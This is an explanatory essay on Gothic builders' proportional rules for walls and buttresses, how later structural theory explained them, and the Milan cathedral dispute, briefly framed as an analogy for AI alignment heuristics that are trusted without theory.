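# Gothic proportion rules, the theory that explained them, and what they suggest for AI alignment

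## What holds up a Gothic vault, and what could its builders calculate?

Gothic architecture began in France in the twelfth century and spread across western Europe over the next four hundred years. Its great churches have stone ceilings, called vaults, above tall walls full of glass. The choir of Notre-Dame in Paris was complete in 1182, according to the French education site Éduscol, and many churches nearly as old are still in use. The master masons who designed them had no science of forces. They sized a wall or a buttress as a simple fraction of the width that the vault had to cross, and the results mostly stood. A famous exception is the choir of Beauvais, which fell in 1284.

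Engineers took a long time to work out why. Huerta (2024), in *El análisis gráfico de equilibrio de arcos, bóvedas y edificios*, follows their attempts to draw the path of forces through masonry. By the middle of the nineteenth century they had the tools to do this for whole buildings, but the profession came to regard such drawings as approximate or simply wrong. In the 1960s Jacques Heyman, an engineer at Cambridge, turned to plastic theory, a way of assessing structures by how they would collapse, which other engineers had devised for steel frames. He used it to show that a stone building will stand if forces that balance its loads can pass through it without leaving the stone. A good explanation of the rules thus came some seven or eight centuries after the rules themselves.

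AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it relies on alignment heuristics, methods that developers trust because they have worked in tests, without a theory that shows they must work. Gothic masons were in much the same position, but a theory was later developed for their rules, so we can now ask which ones deserved trust and under what conditions.

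### One bay, from the vault to the ground

Masons built a Gothic church as a row of repeating units called bays. The University of Virginia's account of Salisbury Cathedral describes a bay as a square or rectangle with a vertical support, or pier, at each corner. A vault covers the top. Its thin curved panels are called webs, and the stone arches that run along its diagonals and between the piers are called ribs. The span of an arch or vault is the clear width it crosses.

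An arch consists of wedge-shaped stones called voussoirs. Its lower surface is the intrados, its upper surface is the extrados, and the level where it starts to curve away from its support is the springing. An arch cannot stand until it is complete, so the masons laid the voussoirs on a temporary timber support, the centring, and removed it once the last stone was in place. Masons used much the same method when they rebuilt the crossing of Notre-Dame after the fire of 2019, setting the new voussoirs on a wooden structure, according to Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris' *Restoration of the vaults and masonry*.

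An arch pushes outwards on its supports as well as down. Half an arch standing alone would topple inwards, because its weight hangs over empty space. In a complete arch, the two halves lean against each other at the crown, the top of the arch, and each holds the other up by pushing it outwards. Only the support at the foot of each half can balance this push. To keep the half still, the support must push inwards equally hard, so the foot pushes outwards on the support with the same force. This outward push is called the thrust.

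The size of the thrust follows from balancing the turning effects about the foot. Let *W* be the weight of the half-arch, *a* the horizontal distance from the foot to the line along which that weight acts, *r* the height of the crown above the foot, and *H* the thrust. Then

*H* × *r* = *W* × *a*, so *H* = *W* × *a* / *r*.

Suppose the half-arch weighs 100 kilonewtons (kN; 1 kN is about the weight of 100 kilograms), its weight acts 2 metres in from the foot, and the crown is 5 metres up. The outward thrust is 40 kN. If the crown rises to 8 metres and the rest stays roughly the same, the thrust drops to 25 kN. A pointed arch can reduce thrust in this way because it can rise higher over a given span than a semicircle can. According to Columbia University's *The Gothic Structural Revolution*, Gothic builders took the pointed arch from Islamic sources and used it to reduce outward thrust.

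An arch starts pushing outward on its supports as soon as the centring is removed, and it never stops. The supports always give a little, so the arch spreads and cracks open between some of the voussoirs. The cracks look alarming but are normal, and Heyman's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* describes the cracked arch as perfectly stable.

In each bay, the webs carry their own weight to their edges, where the ribs are. According to Lester's *Amiens Cathedral*, a note on vaults that masons finished in the 1230s, the ribs channel the whole weight of the vault into slender piers. Scholars dispute this traditional reading. *Structural Behaviour Of Gothic Vaults* (Valcárcel, Domínguez and colleagues, 2003) describes one camp, following the nineteenth-century architect Viollet-le-Duc, that thinks the ribs carry everything, and another, following Pol Abraham, that thinks they are useless. Whether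 or not the ribs carry load, the weight comes down to the four corners of the bay.

At the springing, most of the vault's weight goes down the pier. The thrusts of neighbouring bays press against each other along the length of the church and largely cancel, which leaves the push across the church, against the outside walls. The cathedral of Mallorca has a nave (the high central space) about 18 metres wide and 44 metres high, and Fuentes (2018), in *Mechanics of Flying Buttresses*, gives the horizontal thrust of its main vault as 340 kN. That is the weight of about 35 tonnes, pushing sideways near the top of a tall, thin wall.

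In a church with no side aisles, the masons could have put a buttress, a mass of masonry that resists thrust, directly against the wall. Where there are aisles, a flying buttress uses a half-arch to carry the thrust over the aisle to a buttress standing outside. Many churches have two of these half-arches, or flyers, one above the other. At Westminster Abbey, Heyman explains, the lower flyer props the vault, while the upper one resists the wind on the timber roof and helps to stop the roof from spreading. On the south side of the abbey, a cloister occupies the ground where the buttress would have stood, so the masons moved the buttress further out, added a slender pier in between and built the flyers in two spans.

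A flyer is itself an arch, so it pushes inward on the church. Fuentes calculates that each lower flyer at Mallorca weighs 408 kN and pushes on the nave wall with at least 80 kN. This is harmless as long as the vault pushes back. After the fire at Notre-Dame brought down part of the vault, nobody could be sure that what remained of it pushed back hard enough. According to Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris' *Supporting the flying buttresses*, workers fitted 28 timber arches under the flying buttresses between July 2019 and February 2020 so that the buttresses could no longer endanger the vaults.

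The force finally reaches the buttress, which Columbia University suggests thinking of as a piece of the outer wall turned ninety degrees, so that its long side lies in the direction of the push. The thrust enters near the top at a slant. As it travels down, the added weight of the buttress bends its path towards the vertical, and the combined force passes through the foundation into the soil.

### How a stone building can fail

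The thrust of the vault at Mallorca is far too small to crush the stone of a lower flyer. By Fuentes's figures, the flyer has a cross-section of about 1.45 square metres. If it carries the vault's 340 kN, the stress, which is force divided by area, is about 0.23 newtons per square millimetre. Fuentes assumes that the stone crushes at 20, a cautious value, since the weakest sample in tests reached 42. Even so, it would take about 29,000 kN to crush the flyer, some 85 times the thrust of the vault.

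Nineteenth-century engineers expressed the same thing by asking how tall a column of a given stone could be before its own weight crushed its base. The column's width makes no difference, because doubling its cross-sectional area doubles both its weight and the area supporting that weight. Heyman reports a height of 2 kilometres for a medium sandstone and 10 kilometres for granite. The highest Gothic vault, at Beauvais, is 48 metres above the floor. Piers carry much more than their own weight, but in Heyman's round figures even the piers under a cathedral tower are stressed to less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength, and flying buttresses and vault webs to about a hundredth.

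Crushing is a strength failure, in which the material itself gives way. In a stability failure, the structure tips or folds while its stones stay whole. A buttress may turn over about its outer edge. An arch may fold as joints open on its underside in some places and its upper side in others, until the pieces can swing past one another and drop. Stronger stone prevents neither failure. In the opening chapter of a book on masonry, Heyman (2025) lists strength, stiffness and stability as the three things a structural engineer must check, and says only stability is usually critical for masonry.

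The stress in a Gothic building is usually too low to crush the stone, but there are exceptions. Boothby and Coronelli's *The Stone Skeleton* (2024), a reappraisal of Heyman's 1966 article of the same name, which set out the theory, shows crushed stone in a flying buttress at Reims and a small column at Milan. Even when a building's average stress is tiny, the stress can be high at a joint that has cracked open, because the whole force passes through a narrow strip of stone at the edge.

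Stiffness is about how far a building moves under load, and stone buildings move more than their shape would lead you to expect. The outer buttresses at Mallorca lean outwards, and the flyers have sagged as the gap they cross has widened. Experts who inspected them in 1677 and 1739 recommended stone props. Fuentes thinks the props were unnecessary and were recommended out of fear at the sight of the distortion. The gap has widened by at most about 45 centimetres so far, and an upper flyer would not fall until it had widened by 1.38 metres. The experts could see the movement, but without a theory they could not tell how much of it would be dangerous.

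Movement often starts in the ground. The soil under a heavy pier rarely settles evenly, and a buttress that presses harder on its outer edge tends to lean outwards. At Beverley Minster, in northern England, the vaults sag by more than 10 centimetres in places. Boothby and Coronelli attribute this to buttresses that rotated on poor foundations and to creep, the slow deformation of masonry under a constant load. At Canterbury, the survey in *Lessons from structural analysis of a great Gothic cathedral* found the southern flying buttresses cracked and rotating outwards. Settlement is a problem for any theory because, as Heyman (2018) points out in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, nobody can predict how far the footings will settle, and a small settlement can greatly change the forces in the building above.

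### What a master mason knew

A master trained as an apprentice and then a journeyman, and the best trained again in the design office before taking charge of a major work. Sources disagree about how much schooling masters also had. *Technical Challenges in the Construction of Gothic Vaults* calls them illiterate, while Coope (2023), in *Medieval Building Techniques*, describes them as literate, numerate and from quite good families. Schooling may not have mattered much for designing a vault, because the method needed hardly any arithmetic.

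Masons worked by drawing, often at full size. They cut the lines into a floor of stone or plaster and made wood or metal templates from drawings to guide the cutting of the stones. Tracing the Past's *Designing ribs* (2021), based on laser scans of surviving vaults, reconstructs how they set out a rib. In the most common procedure, which needs no numbers, the mason already knows the span of the rib and the height of its top, perhaps because a window arch below has fixed it. He draws a straight line from the springing to the top, then a second line that cuts the first in half at right angles. Every point on this second line is equally far from the springing and the top, so the centre of any circle through both must lie on it. He sets his compass where the second line crosses the level of the springing and draws the curve.

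*Medieval Drawing*, from the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford, contrasts the masons' geometry, which they used to make things, with Euclid's, which is used to prove things. The masons' geometry gave them exact control over shape, which is mostly what keeps masonry standing, but no information about force.

A mason could weigh a block of stone, but he had no way to work out the size of a sideways push. Some of the necessary science did exist. William Whewell notes in an 1858 history that medieval mathematicians never lost knowledge of the lever's properties, and the formula for thrust above relies on turning effects of that kind. The larger gap was the composition of forces, the rule for combining two forces that act in different directions into one. Leonardo da Vinci searched for it in many trials with loaded cords. Most historians credit it to Simon Stevin, who published it in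 1586, after the great age of Gothic building had ended.

A made-up buttress shows why that rule matters. It is 6 metres deep and weighs 5,000 kN, with the weight acting down its middle, and a thrust of 340 kN reaches it 30 metres above the ground, which is close to the situation at Mallorca. If the two forces are drawn as arrows, one starting where the other ends, the combined force is the arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. It leans outwards by 340 parts in 5,000, so over 30 metres it moves about 2 metres from the middle. The outer face is 3 metres from the middle, so the buttress stands. If the buttress weighed only 3,000 kN, the force would move 3.4 metres and pass outside the base, and the buttress would tip over even though the stress in its stone was low. This calculation takes a minute with the rule, but a thirteenth-century master could not have done it.

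The builder also could not look up the strength of his stone. Systematic tests of materials came later still, and in 1664 the Royal Society in London was only starting to test how much bending various woods could bear. *What is straight cannot fall* (Walton, 2014) examines the records of expert inquiries at Chartres, Florence and Milan, and finds that when masons argued about whether a building was safe, they used arguments about motion and change that resemble those of the university philosophers, who followed Aristotle. Arguments from the balance of forces at rest replaced these only after the seventeenth century.

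The masons did have a theory of a kind. *Geometry and equilibrium* credits them with a *scientia*, a body of knowledge based on geometry, and treats their structural rules as a way to record forms that had proved stable. A master could build a safe buttress without knowing the thrust on it if he knew the proportions of one that had stood.

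## What were the rules?

Masons rarely wrote these proportions down. The structural rules that survive come from a few booklets and treatises, the oldest from about 1450 and the best known from 1643. Most are proportional rules, which give the size of a part as a fixed fraction of another length, usually the span, whatever the size of the building.

### The German booklets

Three late Gothic texts from the German-speaking lands cover the layout of a whole church. The Vienna booklet, from about 1450, and *Von des Chores Maß und Gerechtigkeit* ("On the measure and proportion of the choir") are anonymous. Lorenz Lechler, architect to the court at Heidelberg, wrote the third in 1516 as advice to his son Moritz. The basic length is the clear width of the choir, the part of the church around the main altar.

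Huerta (2006) explains in *Galileo was Wrong* that the text on the measure of the choir sets the wall's thickness at one tenth of the choir's span and the buttress's depth at three times the wall's thickness. A choir 10 metres wide thus has walls 1 metre thick and buttresses 3 metres deep.

The 3 metres could be measured from the outer or the inner face of the wall. If they start at the outer face, the masonry is 4 metres deep in all. Resistance to tipping grows with the square of the depth, so this masonry would be nearly 80 per cent harder to overturn than masonry 3 metres deep. *Late Gothic design processes* (García Ortega, 2025) compares the three booklets, and for two of them it gives the combined depth of wall and buttress as the span divided by 3.3. That is almost exactly three tenths of the span, so the 3 metres probably include the wall, and the buttress sticks out by only 2 metres.

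Lechler also makes the walls and piers a tenth of the span thick. He makes each side aisle half as wide as the central space and allows a height from one and a half to three times the span. A choir with a 10-metre span would therefore have 1-metre walls whether it was 15 or 30 metres high. Across the three booklets, wall thickness varies from a fifteenth to a tenth of the span.

Working masters were at least as flexible. Around 1524 Juan de Álava drew a plan for the Dominican church of San Esteban in Salamanca. The plan survives because of a lawsuit over the building. The main chapel is 42 feet wide, so a wall of one tenth would be a little over 4 feet thick. Álava made it 6 feet, or a seventh of the span. But his buttresses project less than those in the German booklets, and wall and buttress together come to the span divided by 3.2, very close to the German total. García Ortega thinks Álava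 got several of his other dimensions by taking the thickness of the chapel wall and adding or subtracting a foot or two. All the measurements Álava wrote on the plan are whole numbers of feet, which suggests he used arithmetic rather than a construction with compasses. He could fix all of these thicknesses on the ground plan, without a drawing of the church's height.

In the German texts, the thickness of the wall also determined the size of small parts such as the ribs and the mullions (the upright stone bars that divide a window). The mason drew a square with sides equal to the wall thickness, marked the middle of each side and joined the four marks. This gave him a smaller square, turned through 45 degrees, with half the area of the first and sides 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as long. He could repeat this step as often as he liked, so a wall 1 metre thick would give him squares with sides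 of 71, 50, 35 and 25 centimetres. He took the outlines of the templates for cutting the stone from such squares.

Masons could do this without knowing the value of √2. When they wanted numbers, they used a convenient approximation. Lechler's manuscripts include drawings of a small mullion 5 units long and a large one 7 units long, a ratio of 1.4, which is about one per cent less than √2. In principle, once a patron had settled the width of the choir, the master could work out everything else, down to the profile of a window bar.

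### Derand's construction

A flat arch pushes outwards harder than a steep one, but a fixed fraction like three tenths is the same whatever the arch's shape. A more subtle rule takes the shape into account. François Derand, a French Jesuit architect, printed it in 1643, and François Blondel included it in a treatise of 1675 so influential that the rule is often named after him. According to Gaetani, Monti and colleagues in *Masonry cross vaults*, Derand made clear that the rule came from Gothic practice.

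The mason starts with the transverse arch, which crosses the church from wall to wall, and divides its intrados into three equal lengths. He draws a straight line from one of the two division points down to the nearer springing, then extends the line by the same distance. The end of the line marks the outer face of the buttress, so the buttress is exactly as deep as the horizontal distance between the division point and the springing.

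If the arch is a semicircle, each third covers 60 degrees, so the division point lies 60 degrees round from the springing. Horizontally, it is halfway between the springing and the centre line. That distance is half the radius, or a quarter of the span, so the buttress is span/4.

In an equilateral pointed arch, each side is an arc centred on the opposite springing, with a radius equal to the span. Each arc covers 60 degrees, which makes 120 degrees of curve in all and 40 degrees for each third. The depth is then

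span × (1 − cos 40°) = 0.234 × span.

A flat arch with an arc of 120 degrees rises only 0.29 of its span. The same construction gives it a buttress 0.30 of the span deep. This fraction approaches one third as the arch gets flatter, and two ninths, or 0.22, as a pointed arch gets taller. On a span of 12 metres, the semicircle needs a buttress 3 metres deep, the equilateral arch 2.8 metres and the flat arch 3.6 metres.

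So the depth changes in the same direction as the thrust. To see whether it changes by the right amount, we can calculate the thrust of each arch with the formula *H* = *W* × *a* / *r*. If all three arches have the same span and uniform thickness, the equilateral arch pushes about 27 per cent less than the semicircle, and the flat arch about 65 per cent more.

The depth should not change by as much as that, because a deeper buttress is heavier and its weight also acts further from the edge over which it would tip. Treat the buttress as a solid block of depth *d*, width *w* and height *h*, made of masonry that weighs *γ* per cubic metre, with the thrust *H* acting at the top. The thrust turns the block about its outer edge with an effect of *H* × *h*. The block's weight is *γwdh*, and it resists at a distance of *d*/2. The block is on the point of tipping when the two effects are equal:

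*H* × *h* = *γwdh* × *d*/2, so *d*² = 2*H* / (*γw*).

The depth needed therefore grows with the square root of the thrust. Compared with the semicircle, the flat arch needs a buttress about 28 per cent deeper, but Derand's construction makes it only 21 per cent deeper. The equilateral arch needs one about 14 per cent shallower, but the construction makes it only 6 per cent shallower. Relative to the semicircle, then, the rule is slightly wasteful for pointed arches and slightly less safe for flat ones.

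Giuseppe Valadier, a Roman architect, objected in 1832 that the method left out the thickness of the arch and the height of the buttress. He was right about the thickness. An arch twice as thick weighs twice as much and pushes twice as hard, but the construction gives it the same buttress. This does no harm as long as builders make all arches about equally thick relative to their span. According to Gaetani and colleagues, the Spanish architect Hernán Ruiz the Younger included the thickness of the arch in his 1560 rule for the buttress, and wanted it to be at least a tenth of the span.

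The objection about height is much weaker. In the calculation above, the height *h* cancels out because a taller buttress gives the thrust more leverage but also weighs more. In a real church the vault presses down on the buttress as well as pushing it sideways. This extra weight helps a low buttress more than a high one, so a low buttress can be somewhat shallower, but beyond a certain height the depth needed hardly changes.

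Buttresses became deeper in the Renaissance. In a 1567 treatise, Pietro Cataneo made the supports of his aisle vaults one third of the span. Huerta writes that Gothic rules set buttress depth at about a quarter of the span and Renaissance rules at between a third and a half, and notes that Gothic vaults are much lighter.

### Gil's square roots

Rodrigo Gil de Hontañón, a leading Spanish master of the sixteenth century, took over the works at San Esteban in 1556. He wrote a treatise on design around 1550, and much of it survives because Simón García copied it into a manuscript of 1681. In the treatise, Gil admits that he had often looked for a sufficient rule for the buttress a vault needs and had never found one. He had asked other architects, Spanish and foreign, and none of them seemed to have a proven rule beyond his own judgement. When he asked how they knew that a buttress was big enough,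 they answered that the vault needed that much, but could not say why.

Gil offered formulas anyway. *The Mechanization of Design in the 16th Century*, a study of the surviving fragments, discusses seven for the depth of a buttress under an arch or a rib vault. It traces them to new trials, traditional Gothic geometry and his own arithmetic, and finds no sign that he derived them from the medieval science of weights.

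His formula for a rib vault looks very different from a fraction of the span. In modern notation it is

*d* = ⅔ × √(*h* + ⅔ × *R*),

where *d* is the depth of the buttress, *h* is the height of the springing above the ground, and *R* is the total length of the ribs that come down on the buttress, each measured from the springing to its upper end. All the lengths are in Castilian feet of about 28 centimetres. The total length of rib acts as a rough measure of how much vault the buttress has to hold up.

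Take a star vault, the late Gothic type in which extra ribs between the main ones form a star. Let the bay be 40 feet square, with the springing 40 feet up and semicircular main ribs. One buttress receives half of a transverse arch (about 31 feet), half of each of two diagonals (44 feet each) and four of the extra ribs (say 38 feet each), about 270 feet in all. Then

*d* = ⅔ × √(40 + 180) = 9.9 feet,

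which is almost exactly a quarter of the span. Now double every length, so that the span and the height are 80 feet and the ribs add up to 540. The formula gives

*d* = ⅔ × √(80 + 360) = 14.0 feet,

or 17 or 18 per cent of the span. The size of the church has doubled, but the buttress is only 1.41 times as deep.

| Rule | Buttress at a span of 40 feet | Buttress at a span of 80 feet |
|---|---|---|
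| Measure of the choir (3/10 of the span) | 12 feet | 24 feet |
| Derand, semicircular arch (1/4) | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| Cataneo (1/3) | 13.3 feet | 26.7 feet |
| Gil, star vault as above | 9.9 feet | 14.0 feet |

For small vaults the difference is reversed. At a span of 20 feet, Gil's formula gives 7 feet, more than a third of the span.

Unlike a proportional rule, Gil's formula also gives an answer that depends on the unit of measurement. A quarter of the span is the same length in feet or metres, but Gil takes the square root of a number of feet and treats the result as feet. For the 40-foot bay, this gives a buttress 9.9 feet deep, or 2.8 metres. The same calculation done in metres gives 5.2 metres. A physical law could not depend on the unit in this way. Gil's formula is a fit to buildings he knew, measured in feet.

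Gil's square-root formula may be right for some buttresses. *The medieval 'scientia' of structures*, a study of his rules, concludes that he found them by experience and that they give correct dimensions. According to the study, one case they suit is the buttress for a thin, dome-shaped vault, and the tipping calculation shows why a square root could be right there. Suppose the span doubles but the vault's thickness stays the same. The vault then has four times the area, and so four times the weight and thrust. If the buttress becomes twice as wide, *d*² goes up by a factor of 4/2, and *d* by √2, or 1.41, the same factor as in Gil's formula. If the vault had also become twice as thick, a buttress of constant proportions would have been right. *Why could the same proportions serve at any size?* covers that case.

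Gil's formula also includes the height, which affects the result about as much as it should. If the springing of the 40-foot vault goes up from 40 feet to 80 and nothing else changes, the buttress grows from 9.9 feet to 10.7.

### Rules of form

Much of what Gothic masters wrote about proportion has little to do with whether a building stands. The best example is a booklet on pinnacles, the small stone spires on top of buttresses, which Matthäus Roriczer published in Regensburg in 1486. Roriczer begins with a square for the base and draws smaller, rotated squares inside it, the same method used for the mullions. He completes the ground plan from these squares, then gets the height by stacking lengths taken from the plan. German masters called this last step *Auszug*, or "pulling out".

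Roriczer taught a procedure with a fixed order of steps, but a designer could start from a different figure, stop earlier or use a different length for the height, and end with quite a different pinnacle. This helps to explain why Gothic buildings vary so much more than classical ones, even though their designers worked in a disciplined way. A classical architect could copy the proportions of an admired column from a book, while a Gothic apprentice learned a method of drawing that could produce a different design each time.

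On large buildings, the masters combined this procedure with simple fractions. The west tower of the church at Ulm, in southern Germany, which Ulrich von Ensingen designed in the 1390s, is square at the bottom and octagonal higher up. If the distance from the centre of the tower to the centre line of a buttress is 1, the inner faces of the walls and buttresses are at 0.8, because the walls and buttresses are a quarter as wide as the open space between them. The octagon's position is not a simple fraction, but it can be found with a compass. A line from the centre towards a corner of the octagon runs at 22.5 degrees to the axis and crosses the buttress centre line 1.082 from the centre. Swinging a compass set to that length round to the diagonal of the square gives a point 0.765 from the centre along each axis. The surviving plans put the face of the octagon there, just inside the buttresses.

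A construction that fits a drawing may not be the one the draughtsman used, and people have drawn so many lines over Gothic plans that some were bound to match. Konrad Hecht, a German scholar, examined such schemes around 1970, rejected most of them and argued that the masters worked with whole numbers of feet. At Ulm the geometric explanation is more convincing than most because it accounts for a small difference, between 0.765 and 0.8, that a simple fraction does not. Álava's plan for San Esteban, where the thicknesses are whole numbers, better supports Hecht's view.

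The two kinds of rule carry very different risks. A slightly wrong pinnacle looks clumsy, but a buttress half as deep as it should be may bring down the vault. The German booklets do not mark this difference, and they use the same wall thickness both to hold up the church and to set the size of the window bars. Gil comes closer. *The Mechanization of Design in the 16th Century* distinguishes two aims in his work, which are to reconcile Gothic with classical proportions and to set up an independent science of structural design. Only the structural rules, which fix the thickness of arches and walls and the depth of buttresses, need an explanation in terms of force.

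### What did the earlier builders use?

All of these rules were written down long after the most famous Gothic buildings were built. The choir of Beauvais fell in 1284. The Vienna booklet came more than a century and a half later, Lechler's instructions more than two centuries later, and Derand's treatise about three and a half centuries later. Nobody has found a structural rule written down by a builder of one of the great French choirs. The main document from their time is a collection of drawings by Villard de Honnecourt, a thirteenth-century draughtsman, with scattered comments but no connected account of how to design a church. Most other construction records are accounts of money spent.

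We therefore have to infer which rules those builders used, partly from the conservatism of the trade. Roriczer claimed to be passing on the methods of the "Junkers of Prague", the Parler family of masons, who dominated building in central Europe from the middle of the fourteenth century. If he was right, some of the drawing methods were more than a hundred years old when he published them. But the Parlers worked several generations after Beauvais, and Roriczer's booklet is about pinnacles.

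The other evidence is the buildings. Huerta draws Derand's construction over the Sainte-Chapelle in Paris, from the 1240s, and over the much wider cathedral of Gerona in Spain. Comparisons like this can show that a builder's proportions agree with a later rule, but not that he knew the rule. The German booklets and Derand's construction give similar buttress depths, between about a quarter and a third of the span. A master who had never heard of either could easily have ended up in the same range by copying the buttresses of a church he admired.

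Some masters went well outside it. Huerta calls the outer buttresses at Mallorca the biggest in Gothic architecture. They are 8 metres deep, which he describes as approaching half the span. The builder loaded the main vault with walls and pyramids of stone to steady the tall, thin columns beneath it, and this extra weight increased the thrust. A rule based only on the span or the curve of the arch would have given a buttress little more than half as deep.

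The German rules and Derand's construction also suit a different kind of choir, one without aisles, where the buttress stands directly against the wall. The great French choirs have aisles and flyers. A master at Beauvais had to decide how thick to make a flyer, how high to set it against the wall and how deep to make the buttress behind it. The rules above don't cover the first two decisions, and no surviving text shows how he made any of the three.

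## How did masons come to trust a rule?

Whatever rule the master at Beauvais followed, he could check it only by looking at buildings. An older church with a similar vault served as a full-size model. If its buttresses had held up a 12-metre vault for sixty years, a master who gave the same proportions to his own 12-metre vault was repeating a trial that had already succeeded.

Masters learned more when somebody departed from the model. Stalley, in *Innovation in English Gothic Architecture*, describes a case at Durham Cathedral. The masons there kept the choir walls solid below the vault, presumably because they thought a stone vault needed solid support. Shortly after 1100 they built another heavy vault over the north transept, above a wall with a passage running through it. It held, and English builders repeated the arrangement many times. But by 1235 the choir vault, above the solid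 walls, was full of cracks, and masons later took it down and rebuilt it.

Masons could also have used small models. Anyone can cut small voussoirs, stack them without glue and see whether the arch stands. Huerta's *Block models of the masonry arch and vault* explains that builders can safely judge from a small masonry arch, buttress or dome how a full-size one will behave. Huerta thinks this helps to explain the progress of masonry from Roman times to the late Renaissance. His history of such models starts around 1400, though, so it is only a guess that the builders of the great French choirs used them.

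Removing the centring tested the actual structure. A stone vault under a timber roof carries little besides its own weight, so once the centring was gone, the vault and its buttresses bore almost the full load they would ever have to bear. Builders would soon notice a badly undersized buttress. But the test did not show the margin of safety. A buttress 1 per cent deeper than necessary passed just as one twice as deep as necessary did, and a master who copied the first was taking a risk he could not see. The test also came too early to show how the ground would settle, because soil can go on settling under a heavy pier for years.

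Great churches took decades to build, which gave masons time to notice movement and respond. At Salisbury they extended the buttressing while the tower was still going up. At Selby Abbey, in northern England, the monks built a tower over the crossing, where the nave and transepts meet, when only two bays of the nave were complete. The tower's piers sank and pulled the neighbouring arches out of shape. The monks kept the tower and blocked one bay of the gallery to stiffen the wall.

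Masons could draw the wrong lesson from a repair. At Wells, they added two storeys to the crossing tower around 1320, and by 1338 the church below was badly broken. They inserted scissor-shaped strainer arches, and the tower stayed up. Stalley mentions estimates that these arches carry less than a tenth of the tower's load. If so, the masons could easily have credited the arches when the tower survived for other reasons, perhaps just because the ground had stopped giving way.

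A cathedral must also balance at every stage of its construction. *Some Notes on Gothic Building Processes* (Huerta and Ruiz, 2006) discusses this problem, which historians had rarely considered, along with the advice that outside masters gave in the sixteenth century to the builders of Segovia Cathedral, one of the last great Gothic churches in Spain. A flyer built long before the vault, for instance, has only the nave wall to push against. Masters therefore had to get the order of work right as well as the proportions. A mistake in either could deform the building, which made cracks hard to interpret. According to *Lessons from structural analysis of a great Gothic cathedral*, many of the deformations in Gothic cathedrals date from the construction period, when builders removed props too early or had not yet put bracing in place. A master who saw a leaning pier could not easily tell whether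 the pier was too thin or the builders had removed its props too soon.

### The quarrel at Milan

We know most about how masters argued over proportions from Milan, where the cathedral's administrators kept minutes. Work began in 1386 on a church with a nave and four aisles. Measured between the centres of the piers, the nave was 32 braccia wide and each aisle 16, or 96 in all, which is about 57 metres. (A Milanese braccio is about 60 centimetres.)

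As the walls rose, the administrators had to settle the heights. In 1391 they consulted Gabriele Stornaloco, a geometer from Piacenza. He drew an equilateral triangle on the full width of the church, which was 96 braccia. The triangle's height is 96 × √3/2, or 83.1 braccia, which he described as slightly less than 84. He divided 84 by six and set every height at a multiple of 14. The nave vault would start at 56 braccia and reach 84.

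*First Principles* (Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield, 2016) argues that the masons did not need Stornaloco for the arithmetic. They could have measured the triangle on a scale drawing, and a common shortcut, multiplying the base by 26/30, gives a height of 83.2 braccia. His job was to confirm, as an expert, an existing triangular scheme that a German master, Annes of Freiburg, had probably proposed. The scheme did not deal with forces. The triangle gave the height of a vault but not the depth of the buttress that would hold it.

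Soon after Stornaloco's visit, a carpenter began a wooden model that probably showed Stornaloco's scheme. He finished it just as the masters changed their minds about the height. On 1 May 1392, fourteen engineers met and lowered the planned nave vault, which would now start at 52 braccia and reach 76. Heinrich Parler, a German, was the only one to object, and the administrators dismissed him that July. In September they ordered the model hidden in a secluded part of the cathedral.

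James Ackerman, the American historian whose 1949 article made the Milan debates famous, thought the masters had swapped the equilateral triangle for one with sides in the ratio 3:4:5, and called this a "capricious shift in mid-air". Ceriani Sebregondi and Schofield argue more convincingly that the masters kept the equilateral triangle but measured its base across the open space between the nave piers, which is 28 braccia, instead of between the piers' centres. An equilateral triangle 28 braccia wide is about 24 high, and both the figure 24 and the word "triangle" appear in the minutes.

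In 1399 a French master, Jean Mignot, arrived in Milan from Paris, and the following January he presented 54 objections. About 21 concerned structure, and others concerned ornament or small differences in dimensions. The Milanese masters declined to answer 29 of them. On 25 January he concentrated on the most serious. He said the buttresses around the church were too weak and that each should be three times as thick as an interior pier. He also said the four supports for the tower over the crossing were inadequate, and that the church would certainly fall if it were completed with them. He asked for a panel of four, six or twelve of the best engineers from Germany, England or France.

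The masters replied that their buttresses were one and a half times as thick as the piers, and claimed that one braccio of their local stone was as strong as two of French stone. By their reckoning, the buttresses therefore already met his demand for three times the thickness. They added that bigger buttresses would have darkened the church.

The piers are slightly more than 4 braccia thick. If "thick" refers to the depth of the buttress, Mignot wanted buttresses about 12 braccia deep, or 43 per cent of the clear span of the nave, while the masters had built them about 6 braccia deep, or 21 per cent. Mignot's buttress would therefore have been about four times as hard to overturn as theirs. Derand's construction for a pointed arch of this shape gives 23 per cent, although it suits churches without aisles better.

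Neither side had a good argument for its number. Mignot's evidence was a church in France. The masters' argument about strong stone was irrelevant, because strength does not stop a buttress from tipping over, though heavier stone would help a little. They also said that pointed arches do not push on the buttresses, but an equilateral pointed arch pushes only about a quarter less than a semicircular one. Ceriani Sebregondi (2019), in *"Ars sine scientia" or rather "Ars sine geometria"?*, thinks that they meant "push less" and that notaries writing in Latin, which most of the engineers could not read, may have garbled technical points. That is possible, but the masters also argued that what stands straight cannot fall (the phrase Walton's study takes as its title) and compared the four supports around the crossing to the four evangelists around the throne of God.

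By Mignot's account, the most famous exchange began when the masters said that *scientia* had no place in these matters, because *scientia* was one thing and *ars* (practical skill) another. Mignot answered *ars sine scientia nihil est*, "*ars* without *scientia* is nothing". The masters replied that *scientia* without *ars* is nothing, and attributed this to Aristotle. Ackerman took *scientia* to mean theory, including some understanding of the thrust of vaults, and judged the Milanese "quite as deficient in practice as they are in theory". That translation is still common. Pons (2021), in *From Galileo to Navier and Clapeyron*, renders the phrase as practice amounting to nothing without theory. Ceriani Sebregondi points out that the minutes first use the phrase *scientia geometriae* and then shorten it to *scientia*, so the word ought to mean geometry. On this reading, Mignot was complaining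 that the Milanese had departed from Stornaloco's triangle.

Mignot's own project supports her. When the administrators questioned masters and citizens about it in May 1401, the answers showed that it would raise the nave by 8 braccia, almost 5 metres, back to Stornaloco's original height. One of them, Onofrio de' Serina, found this strange, since Mignot had said the building was not solid and now wanted to make it taller. Mignot's supporters replied that the higher version followed the true triangle, and one added that it would be more solid, more beautiful and quicker to build. The majority voted to keep the existing design, and Mignot's employment ended that October.

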